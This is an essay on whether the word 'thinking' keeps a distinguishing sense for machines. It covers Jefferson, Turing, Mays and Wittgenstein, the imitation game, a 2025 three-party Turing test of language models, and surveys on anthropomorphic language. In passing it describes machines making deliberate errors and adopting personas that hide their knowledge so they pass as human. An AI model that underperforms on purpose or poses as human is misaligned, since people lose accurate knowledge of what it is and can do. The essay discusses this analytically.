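# The meaning of "thinking" when applied to systems physically unlike mammals

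## What does it take for "thinking" to distinguish anything?

People learn the word "think" from human examples and readily extend it to dogs, apes and other mammals. Since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, philosophers and scientists have disagreed about whether the word also applies to things with nothing like a mammal's body or brain. They have also disagreed about whether, if it does, it still means what it means when applied to a person, and whether it still distinguishes some things from others.

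Geoffrey Jefferson, a professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, worried about how people were using the word "think". In a London lecture of June 1949, "The Mind of Mechanical Man", he said, "When we hear it said that wireless valves think, we may despair of language." Wireless valves were glass tubes that amplified signals in radios and served as switches in early computers. Mays, in *Can Machines Think?*, quotes the remark and interprets it as a point about the meaning of "machine". Most people use "machine" to mean something without consciousness or will, so "machines think" sounds to them almost like a contradiction.

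Jefferson's own reasons went further than that. He welcomed analogies from physicists and mathematicians, and he allowed that calculating machines worked rather like some simple nervous circuits. According to García (2024), in *Thought experiments in the Jefferson-Turing controversy*, he traced the quarrel to "the use of words" and above all to the machines' lack of opinions and of creative thinking in concepts. Merely using words would not have satisfied him; a machine would have had to form new concepts and find words for them itself. In the lecture's best-known passage, quoted at length by Gonçalves in *Can machines think?*, Jefferson asks for a machine that writes a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it has felt, and that knows it has written it. He also believed that the idea of thinking like machines served harmful political dogmas and wore away religious belief. Garrison, Morton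 and Norman, in *The mind of mechanical man*, reproduce a 1960 postscript in which he called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

Others still make this complaint. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, a recent article on the vocabulary of computing, traces the misuse of such language to Charles Babbage, who designed a mechanical calculator in the 1830s. Ball, in *Was the Turing test always meaningless?*, is scathing about the executives and researchers who claim that today's large language models think like humans.

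Jefferson's remark conflates whether valves think with whether the word "think" still distinguishes anything. If he was right that valves do not think, the word still makes a distinction, since it is true of Jefferson and false of the valve. Despair would be justified only if people began calling valves thinkers and the word then stopped distinguishing things, or began to mark some other difference. So a person can deny that any machine thinks without objecting to the word, while a person who says that some machines think needs to explain what the word still excludes.

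### Three conditions and three failures

A word has a *distinguishing sense* in some domain of things when it is true of some of them and false of others, by a difference in the things and not in the speaker's attitude. For "think", used outside the mammals, a further demand applies, which makes three conditions:

1. The word is true of some things in the domain and false of others.
2. The difference lies in the things.
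3. It is the same difference that the word marks among humans and other mammals.

The word "weed" shows why the second condition is needed. Gardeners distinguish weeds from other plants quite reliably, but a poppy can be a weed in one garden and a prized flower in the next without any difference in the plant itself.

The word "thinking" meets the third condition even though nearly every human being thinks, because it mostly distinguishes one state of a creature from another. It separates a woman working out a route from the same woman following the signs by habit, and someone who believes that the shop is shut from someone who has never considered the matter. Nor does the condition require every thinker to think as an adult human does. Edge's *Don't Be A Chauvinist About Thinking* warns against that assumption and notes that psychologists have already had to loosen it for infants and other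 animals. A word can keep its meaning across large physical differences. For example, "eye" means the same for octopuses and humans, although their eyes evolved separately and are wired differently.

"Think" could fail to meet the conditions in three ways, and other words show how each failure works.

The word "thinking" may come to be **true of everything**. "Magnetic" separates iron nails from wooden pegs. But every material responds at least faintly to a magnetic field, and if "magnetic" meant only that, it would apply to the pegs too. The word would still describe a real fact about matter, but it would no longer distinguish one material from another. Defining thinking as any orderly response to the surroundings runs the same risk.

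The word may **change its sense**. Among batteries, "dead" meets the first two conditions, because a dead battery differs from a charged one and the difference is in the battery. But no battery was ever alive, and a dead battery doesn't differ from a charged one in the way a dead mouse differs from a living one. Mays quotes a warning from Douglas Hartree, a physicist who worked with the early computers, that words such as "memory", "choice" and "judgment", which people habitually use of living things, may mislead when applied to mechanisms. Mays made the same objection to the mathematician Alan Turing, who had proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether a machine thinks with the question of whether it could pass for a human in conversation. Mays wrote that Turing's definition removes the difficulty, but that "thinking" then has little in common with what people normally mean by it.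 He also noticed that Turing had redefined only this word. Turing still wrote of a machine's decisions, punishments and rewards, words that kept their human sense.

The application may also have **no settled truth value**. Mays imagined a gyroscope-driven vehicle halfway between a car and a motorcycle. Someone could know every fact about this vehicle and still have no answer to whether it is a car, because the people who gave the word its use never had to deal with such a thing. Speakers can now agree on an answer, or they can coin a new term, as Mays expected. He suggested "robot" for machines that copy human behaviour without an inner life. Either way, the speakers decide, and the second condition no longer holds for that vehicle.

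Gaps like this do little harm by themselves. "Bald" has no sharp boundary, but we can still tell whether someone is bald in most cases. A gap becomes a problem when it covers exactly the cases in dispute, as it may when we ask whether machines think.

### Four uses of "think"

Whether the third condition holds also depends on which use of the word is in play, since "think" does several jobs even among humans.

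Someone who *holds an opinion* thinks that something is so. "She thinks that the last train leaves at eleven" can be true while she is asleep. *Having a thought occur* is an event, as when a man suddenly realizes, without trying to, that he has left the oven on. *Working something out* is an activity that takes time, can go badly and can be interrupted. A person can also *do something thoughtfully*, as a driver does when she keeps her mind on the road while crossing a narrow bridge. Her attention is part of how she drives and need not be a second activity of thinking about driving.

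The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle did much to distinguish these uses. Sibley (1970) reports in *Ryle and thinking* that he regularly separated pondering, musing and calculating from thinking that something is the case. Ryle's book *The Concept of Mind* came out in 1949, the year of Jefferson's lecture. Bernard Williams, in the London Review of Books' *Ryle Remembered*, credits it with an effective attack on the idea that intelligent action is action supervised by an inner process. Ryle himself thought the book left unresolved how to describe Rodin's *Thinker*, who sits still and only reflects. He later answered that such a man says things to himself or goes over things in his mind, in a suitable setting and manner, and that no further process called thinking lies behind these activities. *The Varieties of Thinking* (1987), a Stanford dissertation, rejects this account of thinking as a manner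 of doing other things.

In human life, the four uses of "think" usually apply together. A woman who works out a sum thereby comes to hold an opinion about the answer, and thoughts occur to her on the way. The uses need not apply together in machines. A route-finding program does something that looks like working out which road is shorter, but it is much less clear that it has an opinion about roads. When Jefferson complained that machines lacked opinions, he was denying that one use of "think" applied to them; a reply that they calculate well concerns another use. If only some of the uses apply to a machine, the question "does it think?" may have no settled answer, even where each of the narrower questions has one.

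### Thinking and its neighbours

Much of the argument about machines switches between thinking and intelligence, consciousness or understanding. The words are close in meaning, but ordinary human cases show that they differ.

*Intelligence* has to do with how well someone copes with problems, and it comes in degrees. Someone can think hard all afternoon and still think badly. Conversely, *The Varieties of Thinking* agrees with Ryle on one point: calling an act intelligent does not imply that a process of thinking produced it. A tennis player can make a clever return without having time to think about it first.

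A state involves *consciousness* if being in it feels like something. Jefferson required this when he demanded a sonnet that came from emotions felt. Mays defended him, arguing that human beings think and will because they sense and feel, and joking that pure thought is found only in Kant's *Critique*. That may well be true of people, but it only gives a reason to expect feeling wherever there is thinking of the human kind. The stronger claim, that "thinks" partly means "feels", fits some uses of the word better than others. The sleeping woman's opinion about the train does not feel like anything to her. The claim seems to fit working something out better, and there is a real dispute about that use.

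*Understanding* is a grasp of what something means or why it holds. A student may think about a proof for a week without understanding it. Her teacher understands it but may not have thought about it for years.

### Four ways of being unlike a mammal

A system can be physically unlike a mammal in its material, its internal organisation, its bodily form and way of life, or its origin. Jefferson's lecture touches on all four without separating them.

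Jefferson appealed to *material* when he pointed to the chemistry of living bodies, including the glands and hormones that add emotion to thought. Turing thought the material mattered little. García quotes his observation that Babbage's engine was to be entirely mechanical, so the use of electricity in both brains and modern computers is only a superficial similarity. *Internal organisation* is how the parts connect and affect each other. Jefferson suggested that the number of synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, might explain how varied an animal's behaviour can be. He also noted that a brain, unlike the calculating machines of his day, can lose a great deal of tissue without serious loss of memory.

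Jefferson's example for *bodily form and way of life* was a mechanical tortoise, of the kind the scientist Grey Walter had proposed, that would shy away from bright light and loud noise. A credulous spectator might take it for a tortoise, but another tortoise would find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate" (quoted in Gonçalves). On *origin*, he objected that a machine answers only questions its operator has arranged beforehand, while human beings build up their minds through education and experience.

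An argument based on one of these differences does not apply to the others, and it is often unclear which difference an argument is about. Jefferson's remarks about hormones, for example, fit two readings. If hormones matter as particular chemicals, then a machine of metal and silicon can never have them. If they matter because they alter the working of the whole brain at once, then an engineer could in principle supply a counterpart.

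### Six test cases

Six cases vary these differences enough to put pressure on any account of thinking.

| Case | Material | Internal organisation | Body and way of life | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Living cells | The standard for comparison | Social, talking land mammal | Evolution, birth, upbringing |
| Octopus | Living cells | Most nerve cells lie in the arms | Soft-bodied hunter in the sea | Evolution, on a line long separate from ours |
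| Thermostat | Metal or electronics | A sensor and a switch | Fixed to a wall | Manufacture |
| Conversing lookup table | Any storage medium | A list of stored replies | Typed text only | Someone fills in the replies beforehand |
| Robot organised exactly like us | Something other than living cells | The same as a human's | As close to ours as its builders like | Manufacture |
| Language model of 2026 | Silicon chips | A large artificial neural network | No body of its own; text and often software tools | Training, largely on human writing |

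Any definition of "thinking" has to fit the human case if the word is to keep its meaning. The octopus is the mildest departure from that case. It has nerve cells and needs of its own, and it can learn to unscrew a jar, so many people will find a definition too narrow if it excludes the octopus from every kind of thinking because its brain is laid out differently. A definition can also be too broad. A thermostat registers the temperature and acts to correct it, and a definition that counts this as thinking probably also covers most things that regulate themselves.

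The lookup table is an imaginary device that holds a ready-made reply for every stage of every possible conversation. It talks as well as a person but works nothing out while it talks. Mays used a cruder version of the idea when he objected that a bank of relays, or monkeys at typewriters, might produce a sonnet, so a sonnet need not come from thoughts and feelings. The robot, also imaginary, has the same *functional organisation* as a human being, meaning the same pattern of relations among inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever its parts are made of. If it does not think, the reason must be its material or origin.

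The language model is the only one of the six that people seriously disagree about in daily life. It is a neural network that its developers train to predict text and then usually train further to answer, reason and act. It differs from a mammal in all four ways, and it learned the word "think" from the writing of people who do think, so its saying "I think" is very weak evidence that it does. Considering each use of the word separately is more informative. A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers is plausibly working something out. It is less plausible that a model holds an opinion if it will defend opposite views to two users in the same minute.

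## Can the way people use the word settle the question?

In his 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing called it dangerous to decide whether machines can think by looking at how people normally use the words "machine" and "think". If common use fixes the meanings, he argued, it is hard to avoid the conclusion that the answer should come from common use too, through a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll, which he thought was absurd.

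Turing was right to reject a poll as a way to find out whether machines can think, but his argument confuses the meaning of a word with the truth of a sentence that contains it. Jewellers and their customers determine what "gold" means by how they use the word, but to find out whether a particular ring is gold, someone has to test the ring rather than poll them. Similarly, the habits of English speakers may determine what a machine would have to be like in order to think, but not whether any machine is like that. Philosophers who study ordinary use are mostly interested in the conditions for applying a word correctly. Ludwig Wittgenstein, for example, looked at the behaviour and circumstances that speakers treat as justifying the use of a word, not at how many people would say yes to a pollster.

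### The imitation game

Turing replaced the question with a game for three players. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who sends them typed questions and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to say which of two witnesses is human.

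The judge in Turing's imitation game reads typed answers and cannot see or hear the players. Turing wanted to separate a person's physical capacities sharply from their intellectual ones, and he saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh. The game therefore hides a machine's material, internal organisation, body and origin, except where one of them affects the conversation.

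The questions can be about almost anything. In Turing's sample dialogue, the witness declines to write a sonnet about the Forth Bridge, solves a small chess problem, and takes about thirty seconds to add two five-digit numbers, getting the wrong answer. Turing explains later in the paper that a machine programmed well for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

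Turing raised an objection to his own imitation game. A man who pretended to be a computer would fail at once because he would be slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he could not think. Similarly, a machine might fail the game because it does something that ought to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if someone can nevertheless build a machine that plays the game well.

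This reply makes the test one-sided. Passing is some evidence that a machine thinks, but a machine that fails may still think in a way that does not produce human-sounding conversation. An octopus would fail too. The test therefore does not help with the systems for which it is least clear whether the word applies, those whose thinking, if they do any, is unlike ours.

The objection is also a problem for Turing's dismissal of "Can machines think?" as too meaningless to deserve discussion. If an inhuman process could deserve to be called "thinking" while failing his test, there must be some standard for applying the word other than the test. Turing never says what that standard is, but he could hardly have found the objection strong without thinking there was one.

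To explain why passing should count, Turing compares the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner asks follow-up questions to discover whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". Jefferson, the neurosurgeon who had asked for a sonnet written from felt emotion, might reply that good answers prove nothing about feeling. Turing thought that this reply, taken to its extreme, implies that the only way to know that a machine or a man thinks is to be that machine or man. People avoid endless argument about each other's minds by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected most of Jefferson's supporters to accept the game rather than give up that convention.

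### Mays and the dictionary

Mays answered Turing in 1952 by appealing to normal usage. Because he could not run a Gallup poll, he consulted the Oxford English Dictionary, which describes a machine as an assembly of mechanical parts, in contrast to "a being having life, consciousness and will". With this contrast in mind, Mays called the puzzle about thinking machines partly of our own making.

If "machine" excludes consciousness by definition, then no machine is conscious, but we cannot learn from the definition whether a computer in a laboratory is a machine in this sense or only looks like one. Mays seems to have partly accepted this. He suggested replacing "machine", with its "emotional overtones of clanging metal", with the neutral word "artifice", and he admitted that calculating machines were very different from looms and steam engines. "Can an artifice think?" contains no contradiction,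 and it is the question Turing wanted to answer.

The contrast in the dictionary may also have just summed up people's experience, and was probably never a rule about meaning. Turing gave this kind of explanation for the common conviction that machines could never be friendly or learn from experience. A man sees thousands of machines in his lifetime, all ugly and built for one narrow purpose, and concludes that machines are necessarily like that. A definition based on experience can turn out to be wrong while the word still refers to the same things. "Atom" comes from a Greek word for something that cannot be cut, but when physicists split the atom, nobody concluded that the things they had split were not atoms.

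People's associations have changed since then as well. For *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Pew Research Center asked American adults in February 2026 which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 per cent, and only 8 per cent mentioned robots or science fiction. The question was about "AI", not "machine", so it does not directly test the dictionary entry, but the result suggests that few people now share the picture that Turing's proposal brought to Mays's mind, of "shapeless masses of metal" sunk in thought like Rodin's statue.

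Mays then said that Turing's definition of thinking leaves little of what people normally mean by the word. But Turing may not have offered a definition. He once called the game "our criterion for 'thinking'", and a criterion can be weaker than a definition. A doctor may use a thermometer reading as a criterion of fever without believing that "fever" means a thermometer reading. Turing also allowed that a machine might think and still do badly in the game, so he can't have believed that thinking *is* doing well in it.

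Mays thought that doing well was not good evidence of thinking. He cited John Locke and René Descartes on a parrot that talked and argued like a man, and said we would be reluctant to credit even this bird with conscious thought. If a machine announced that it had toothache, we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside.

The oral examination can expose a gramophone record, which can't answer a follow-up question, but not a lookup table that stores a reply to any follow-up. Mays was therefore right that the same talk can have different causes, some of which are not thinking. He went too far in assuming that what is missing in those cases must be feeling. The table only retrieves stored replies, which is reason enough to deny that it is working anything out, whatever one believes about the connection between thought and emotion.

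Mays also denied that Jefferson faced the choice Turing had given him. People may know their own states directly and other people's indirectly, so someone can insist on feeling without concluding that only his own mind is knowable. This seems correct. But Mays then needed to explain why typed answers that would satisfy us about a stranger should not satisfy us about a machine. Dictionary definitions don't explain this difference. The obvious suggestion is that we already know the stranger is a living human being, which makes the argument depend on whether being alive matters.

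Mays's last proposal was the new label "robot". A new label helps people distinguish two things that look alike, but it can't establish whether they differ in a given respect. If speakers reserve "robot" for devices with no inner life, they must first find out whether a device has one, and if they use it for every lifelike machine, the word doesn't settle whether any of them has an inner life. Mays himself mentions that two robots develop inner lives at the end of *R.U.R.*, the Karel Čapek play that the word comes from. English speakers have since adopted "chatbot", "language model" and "AI", but they still ask whether these systems think.

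Turing had predicted that usage would change by the end of the century. Mays replied that what mattered was how people used the words in 1952, not how they would use them in A.D. 2000. That is a good reply to anyone who treats a future way of speaking as the answer to a present question. But the usage of 1952 had developed among people who had never met a machine that could hold a conversation. It could help clarify what they were asking about such a machine, and perhaps what would count as evidence, but it could hardly establish whether the machine was thinking.

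In *Thinking And Machines* (1958), H. R. T. Roberts asked what use there is in saying that machines think, a more practical question that he thought philosophers were neglecting. Scientists often extend words, and need to, so the question is whether extending "think" to the complicated activity of machines helps us explain that activity better.

Suppose a language model correctly answers a puzzle about train times. If I say that it worked out the answer rather than reproducing one from its training, I must also expect it to usually get the puzzle right when I change the times. If it does, my description has helped to explain what the model did and to distinguish it from a system that had only memorised old exam papers. If I say that the model "thinks" but no such expectation follows, I have explained nothing. Roberts's question is therefore a useful check on words that have come to apply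 to everything. It is less useful for detecting a change of sense, because a word can explain something even when its sense has changed. "The battery is dead" explains why the torch does not work, although "dead" has a different sense there.

### Turing's forecast about the test

Turing made two forecasts for around 2000. The first was that computers with a storage capacity of about a billion bits would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of correctly telling the computer from the human after five minutes of questioning.

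This did not happen on time. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs tried to fool expert judges, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). The same paper describes a large online game in which players talked to either a person or a language model and guessed which it was. They were right 68 per cent of the time, just under Turing's limit, but the game was easier for the machine than Turing's because players had no human to compare it with.

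In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) used the three-player form with 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 online workers. Each interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The 1,023 usable games had a median of eight messages each.

The programs were three language models and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules. Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, each played with two sets of instructions. One told them little more than to convince the interrogator that they were human. The other also gave them the persona of a shy young person who uses slang and knows about internet culture. When the models used the persona, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games and LLaMa in 56 per cent. Turing's forecast was about the share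 of correct identifications, which is 100 per cent minus the program's success rate, because interrogators had to choose between two witnesses.

| Program | Students who identified the human correctly | Online workers who did so |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 31% | 24% |
| LLaMa with persona | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 72% | 58% |
| LLaMa without persona | 74% | 53% |
| ELIZA | 82% | 73% |
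| GPT-4o without persona | 83% | 75% |

Turing's forecast came true about twenty-five years late. His estimate of the storage was far too low, at least for the machines that have fulfilled the forecast. The "405B" in LLaMa's name stands for 405 billion stored numbers. Even if each took up only one binary digit, they would need about four hundred times the storage he estimated.

His limit of 70 per cent also looks rather generous. Among the online workers, ELIZA came within three points of it, though with only 73 games this could be luck. Some of them chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic for an AI. Interrogators in the 1960s could not have reasoned like that, since they had no polite chatbots to compare it with. A verdict in this game depends partly on what the interrogator expects machines to be like, so the same program can become easier or harder to identify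 as those expectations change.

The effect of the persona is harder to reconcile with Turing's hopes for the test. GPT-4.5 is the same network with or without it, yet interrogators took it for the human about twice as often when it had the persona. It is hard to believe that an instruction to use slang and leave out full stops doubled the model's capacity to think. The same instructions also said that the model had no expansive knowledge of the world and should not pretend to any. A machine may have to hide what it can do in order to pass, which would have made sense to Turing, who included a wrong sum in his 1950 paper.

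The interrogators mostly weren't testing for thought. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning, as in Turing's examples, in only 12 per cent. Not knowing something was one of the more reliable signs that a witness was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a system seems and is not a direct test of intelligence. They resist the suggestion that the models won by simple tricks, because a program has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This is a fair defence of the result as a measure of imitation, but it doesn't show that the models were thinking, and five minutes of small talk gives them little occasion to think.

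### Turing's forecast about the word

The second forecast was that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

*The increasingly human-like way people are engaging with language models* (2025), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, reports a January 2025 survey of 500 American adults who used language models. Thirty-nine per cent said that the model they mainly used showed a capacity to think and reason at least some of the time. Forty-nine per cent thought it was smarter than they were, 32 per cent said that it seemed to have a sense of humour, and 25 per cent said that it acted at least sometimes as if it made moral judgments.

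These figures are easy to misreport. A web page that lists them is titled *Nearly half of U.S. adults believe LLMs are smarter than they are*, but the 49 per cent is a share of LLM users, who made up only about half of American adults at the time. The users who saw some thinking in their chatbot were roughly a fifth of all adults. They were also describing what the model *shows*, and someone could agree that it shows some thinking while believing that this appearance is misleading.

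A more recent poll, YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, asked 1,110 adult citizens in July 2026 to compare AI with people at particular tasks. On questions that require complex reasoning, 33 per cent said that AI is better and 28 per cent that it is worse. The figures were 44 and 18 per cent for factual questions, and 25 and 37 per cent for creative ones. Heavy users of AI rated it more highly on all three. These answers don't directly show whether the respondents would say that AI thinks, since a person can believe that a calculator is better than she is at long division without believing that it thinks.

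*Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines about 600 abstracts from a 2022 computational linguistics conference and 49 news articles from 2023. Three annotators sorted the claims in these texts by how human they made the technology sound. "We trained the model" counted as neutral. "The model learnt" counted as ambiguous, because a specialist reads it as a metaphor and a lay reader may not. "The model understands" and "the model knows" counted as explicitly anthropomorphic.

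By this measure, 88 per cent of the news articles contained some humanising description. For the abstracts, the paper's summary gives 74 per cent, but its breakdown by document comes to 64. A single sentence is enough for an article to be counted. Of all the claims, 77 per cent were neutral, 19 per cent ambiguous and under 4 per cent explicit. Even in the news articles, only about one claim in fourteen was explicit.

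How the words are counted may also explain why another study seems to disagree, since humanising words can appear in most articles and still be rare in each one. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University examined news writing from around the world and found, to their surprise, that writers did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even a verb like "learns" did not always portray the technology as a person in context, News From The States reported.

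Research on change over time mostly finds that humanising language has increased. Shardlow and colleagues trained a program on their labelled abstracts, applied it to the field's whole archive, and found an increase at every venue they examined. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) also reports an increase in computer science, using an automatic score called AnthroScore, which estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit a sentence better than "it" in place of the system's name. The direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size, because AnthroScore had a correlation of only 0.19 with Shardlow and colleagues' human labels, and the best of their own programs reached 0.52.

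*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) analysed the roles that sentences in the news assign to their subjects. It found that after ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, AI appeared more often as a "Cognizer", the one who thinks or knows. Phrases such as "AI said" and "we asked AI" also became much more common. There were few sentences from before the release, so only the changes in the most frequent combinations were statistically significant on their own.

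Turing was thus half right about usage. Many people now speak of machines in mental terms, in private and in print, but they should still expect to be contradicted. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Nanna Inie object even to saying that a system "ignored" something, because only a thing that could have paid attention can ignore. The scientists and philosophers who complain about claims that chatbots think are part of the "general educated opinion" that Turing expected to change.

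### Belief, meaning or convenience

Turing mentioned the use of words and educated opinion together, but either can change without the other. Doctors used to blame most stomach ulcers on stress and now blame many of them on a bacterium, but they still mean the same thing by "ulcer". Astronomers stopped calling Pluto a planet in 2006 because they adopted a new definition of "planet". People who know that the earth turns still say that the sun sets, because it is the easiest thing to say.

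When more people say that chatbots think, they may have come to believe that chatbots do what humans do when they think. They may have begun to use "think" in a wider or a second sense, or they may just find the word handy. Which explanation is right matters to the disagreement between Jefferson and Turing, because if the word has changed its sense, Turing's forecast could come true in every detail without any machine having done what Jefferson said machines could not do.

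People use the word partly because it is convenient. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), an essay on the Blog of the APA, imagines a man named Kareem who regards ChatGPT as nothing more than a sophisticated program but still finds it hard to avoid "know", "think" and "understand". So do the rest of us, because these words help people write good prompts, anticipate what the system will do and describe its errors to each other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" can encourage readers to think of an intentional speaker. Perhaps it can, but people also say that a clock says ten past four without believing that the clock intends to say anything. Counting verbs therefore doesn't show which writers mean them literally. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* makes claims only about the journalists'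 language and leaves open what they believed.

There is also some experimental evidence that changing the words used about AI need not change people's opinions of it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American volunteers seven or eight pages about language models or recommendation systems, written in either humanising or neutral language. The humanising version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the neutral one referred to the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, the 815 people whose answers counted were asked who is responsible when AI does harm, whether humans will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests work and whether it is good for society. The wording made little or no difference to their answers.

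Another group read articles about the dangers of AI. Their opinions did shift, and afterwards they described a chatbot in more human terms. A change of opinion may therefore lead to a change of wording more readily than the reverse, although these readers could also have picked up the wording from the articles, which the researchers had not edited. A more important limitation is that the questions were about the consequences of AI, and someone could change her mind about whether a model thinks without changing her answers to them. The experiment also lasted a single session, so it can't rule out a slow effect from years of reading such language. Presentation may matter more when the question is about minds. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025), an experimental paper, reports such an effect.

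*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that surveys tend to treat what respondents say as what they believe, although a person can say that a chatbot is conscious without believing it. The paper also distinguishes public attributions from private ones, and saying outright that a chatbot is conscious from implying it, for example by saying that it cares. The same cautions apply to "thinks". How people behave towards AI is no simple guide to their beliefs either. In a later survey, described in Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, 27 per cent of American adult internet users had social or emotional interactions with AI, and a third of those regarded it as a friend. Some of them presumably believe that their friend thinks, but people also confide in diaries and argue with their cars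 without believing that these things think.

Researchers could get better evidence by asking people which inferences they would accept when they use the word. Suppose a user says of a chatbot, "It thinks the meeting is on Thursday." If she means what she would mean about a colleague, she should expect the chatbot to give the same day if asked again tomorrow, to plan around it, and to notice a conflict when she mentions a flight on Thursday morning. If she expects none of this, she is using the word either loosely or in a sense that implies less.

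A researcher could also tell users that the chatbot they had been talking to was a lookup table, with every reply written in advance. Users who believed it was working things out, in the ordinary sense, should then stop saying that it "thinks". Those for whom "thinks" has come to mean "gives sensible answers" have no reason to stop, since the answers are as sensible as before. Those who used the word for convenience may well keep using it, but if pressed they will say they never believed it was thinking.

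## Does "thinks" apply only to what lives and behaves like us?

Wittgenstein held that people learn mental words from what living human beings say and do. Some of his readers argue that if "thinks" gets its meaning this way, the word has no application to a very different sort of thing. On their view, saying that such a thing thinks is not a factual mistake, and saying that it doesn't think is no more correct.

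Wittgenstein raised the question of thinking machines long before Turing's 1950 paper. In the *Blue Book*, dictated to students in Cambridge in 1933 and 1934, he compares it with the question of whether a machine can have toothache. People will say that a machine can't, and they mean that the idea makes no sense, not that every machine examined so far has been free of toothache. Later in the book he contrasts the question about thinking with one that someone might have asked a century earlier, whether a machine could liquefy a gas. The only trouble then was that nobody knew of a machine that could do it. But "A machine thinks" "seems somehow nonsensical", as though someone had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

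Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, describe two ways to read these passages. On the straightforward reading, Wittgenstein holds that whether a machine can think is a question about concepts, which science can't answer. On the other, he notices an urge to call the sentence absurd and wants to know where it comes from. The word "seems" favours the second reading, as does the discussion that follows, where he warns that our language makes it tempting to draw misleading analogies between experiences and materials.

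Not everyone feels this urge, either. Livengood and Sytsma asked 65 native English speakers online, "Could a machine think?", and 17 said yes. When other people were asked about a computer or a robot instead, 27 out of 75 said yes for a computer and 27 out of 56 for a robot, though almost everyone agreed that both are machines. The samples were small, and only the difference between "machine" and "robot" was statistically significant. Those who said no may have found the idea false rather than nonsensical, and it is hard to imagine a quarter of respondents saying yes to a nonsensical idea, such as the number 3 having a colour. The philosopher David Cockburn accepted in 1994 that anyone who sides with Wittgenstein must explain why so many people who have never read any philosophy readily talk about minds in things quite unlike us.

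### Stones, flies and dolls

Wittgenstein's best-known statement on the subject is in §281 of *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953. There he says that only living human beings and whatever "resembles (behaves like)" them can be said to have sensations, see or be blind, hear or be deaf, and be conscious or unconscious. Techio, in *Seeing Souls*, takes this as a claim about the conditions for ascribing such words to others, not a theory of what sensations are. The negative words matter as much as the positive ones, since nobody would call a stone blind even though it doesn't see.

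The next remarks deal with apparent exceptions. A pot in a fairy tale can see and hear, but it can also talk. Children say that their dolls are in pain, but Wittgenstein calls this a secondary use of the word, and asks us to imagine people who pitied only dolls. We would hardly know what to make of their pity. In §284 he says we can't see how a stone could have sensations, but the difficulty disappears when we look at a wriggling fly. A fly has six legs, compound eyes and nothing much like a face, so whatever resemblance he had in mind can't have been a close bodily one.

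Wittgenstein returns to machines in §§357–361. He notes that we don't say a dog may be talking to itself, though not because we know its soul so thoroughly. On whether a machine could think, he answers that the human body comes as close as anything to being such a machine. When an imagined objector insists that a machine surely can't think, he denies that this is an empirical statement and says that we call only a human being, and what is like one, a thinker. He adds that we also say it of dolls and "no doubt of spirits too". His inclusion of spirits suggests that he didn't believe thinkers must have bodies like ours.

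The word "thinking" also has less uniform uses than "pain". In *Zettel*, a collection of remarks published after his death, Wittgenstein (1967) calls thinking a widely ramified concept that takes in many manifestations of life, and he advises against expecting the word to have a uniform use. It covers holding an opinion, being struck by a thought, working something out and driving thoughtfully across a bridge. A creature may resemble us enough for one of these uses to apply but not another.

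### Criteria and symptoms

In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein separates two kinds of answer to the question "How do you know?" His example is angina, by which he means a throat infection. If medicine defines angina as an inflammation caused by a particular bacillus, a doctor who finds the bacillus in a patient's blood has found a *criterion* of angina, something that counts as angina by definition. An inflamed throat is only a *symptom*, because doctors learned from experience that it goes with the bacillus.

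He applies the same distinction to toothache. People learn the word by seeing others hold their cheeks and groan. If someone then notices that a red patch always appears on the cheek at the same time, the patch becomes a symptom, and they can justify relying on it by pointing to past cases. If asked why holding the cheek should count, they have no earlier discovery to point to, because it counts by a convention about the word.

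Finding the bacillus settles whether a patient has the disease, but a man without a toothache can hold his cheek and groan to get out of work. Many later readers of Wittgenstein therefore treat behavioural criteria as good evidence, which further facts can override. Someone who understands "toothache" knows that such behaviour justifies using the word, and also knows what would make her take it back. Wittgenstein observed that doctors often could not say which signs of a disease were criteria and which were symptoms, and saw no great harm in this.

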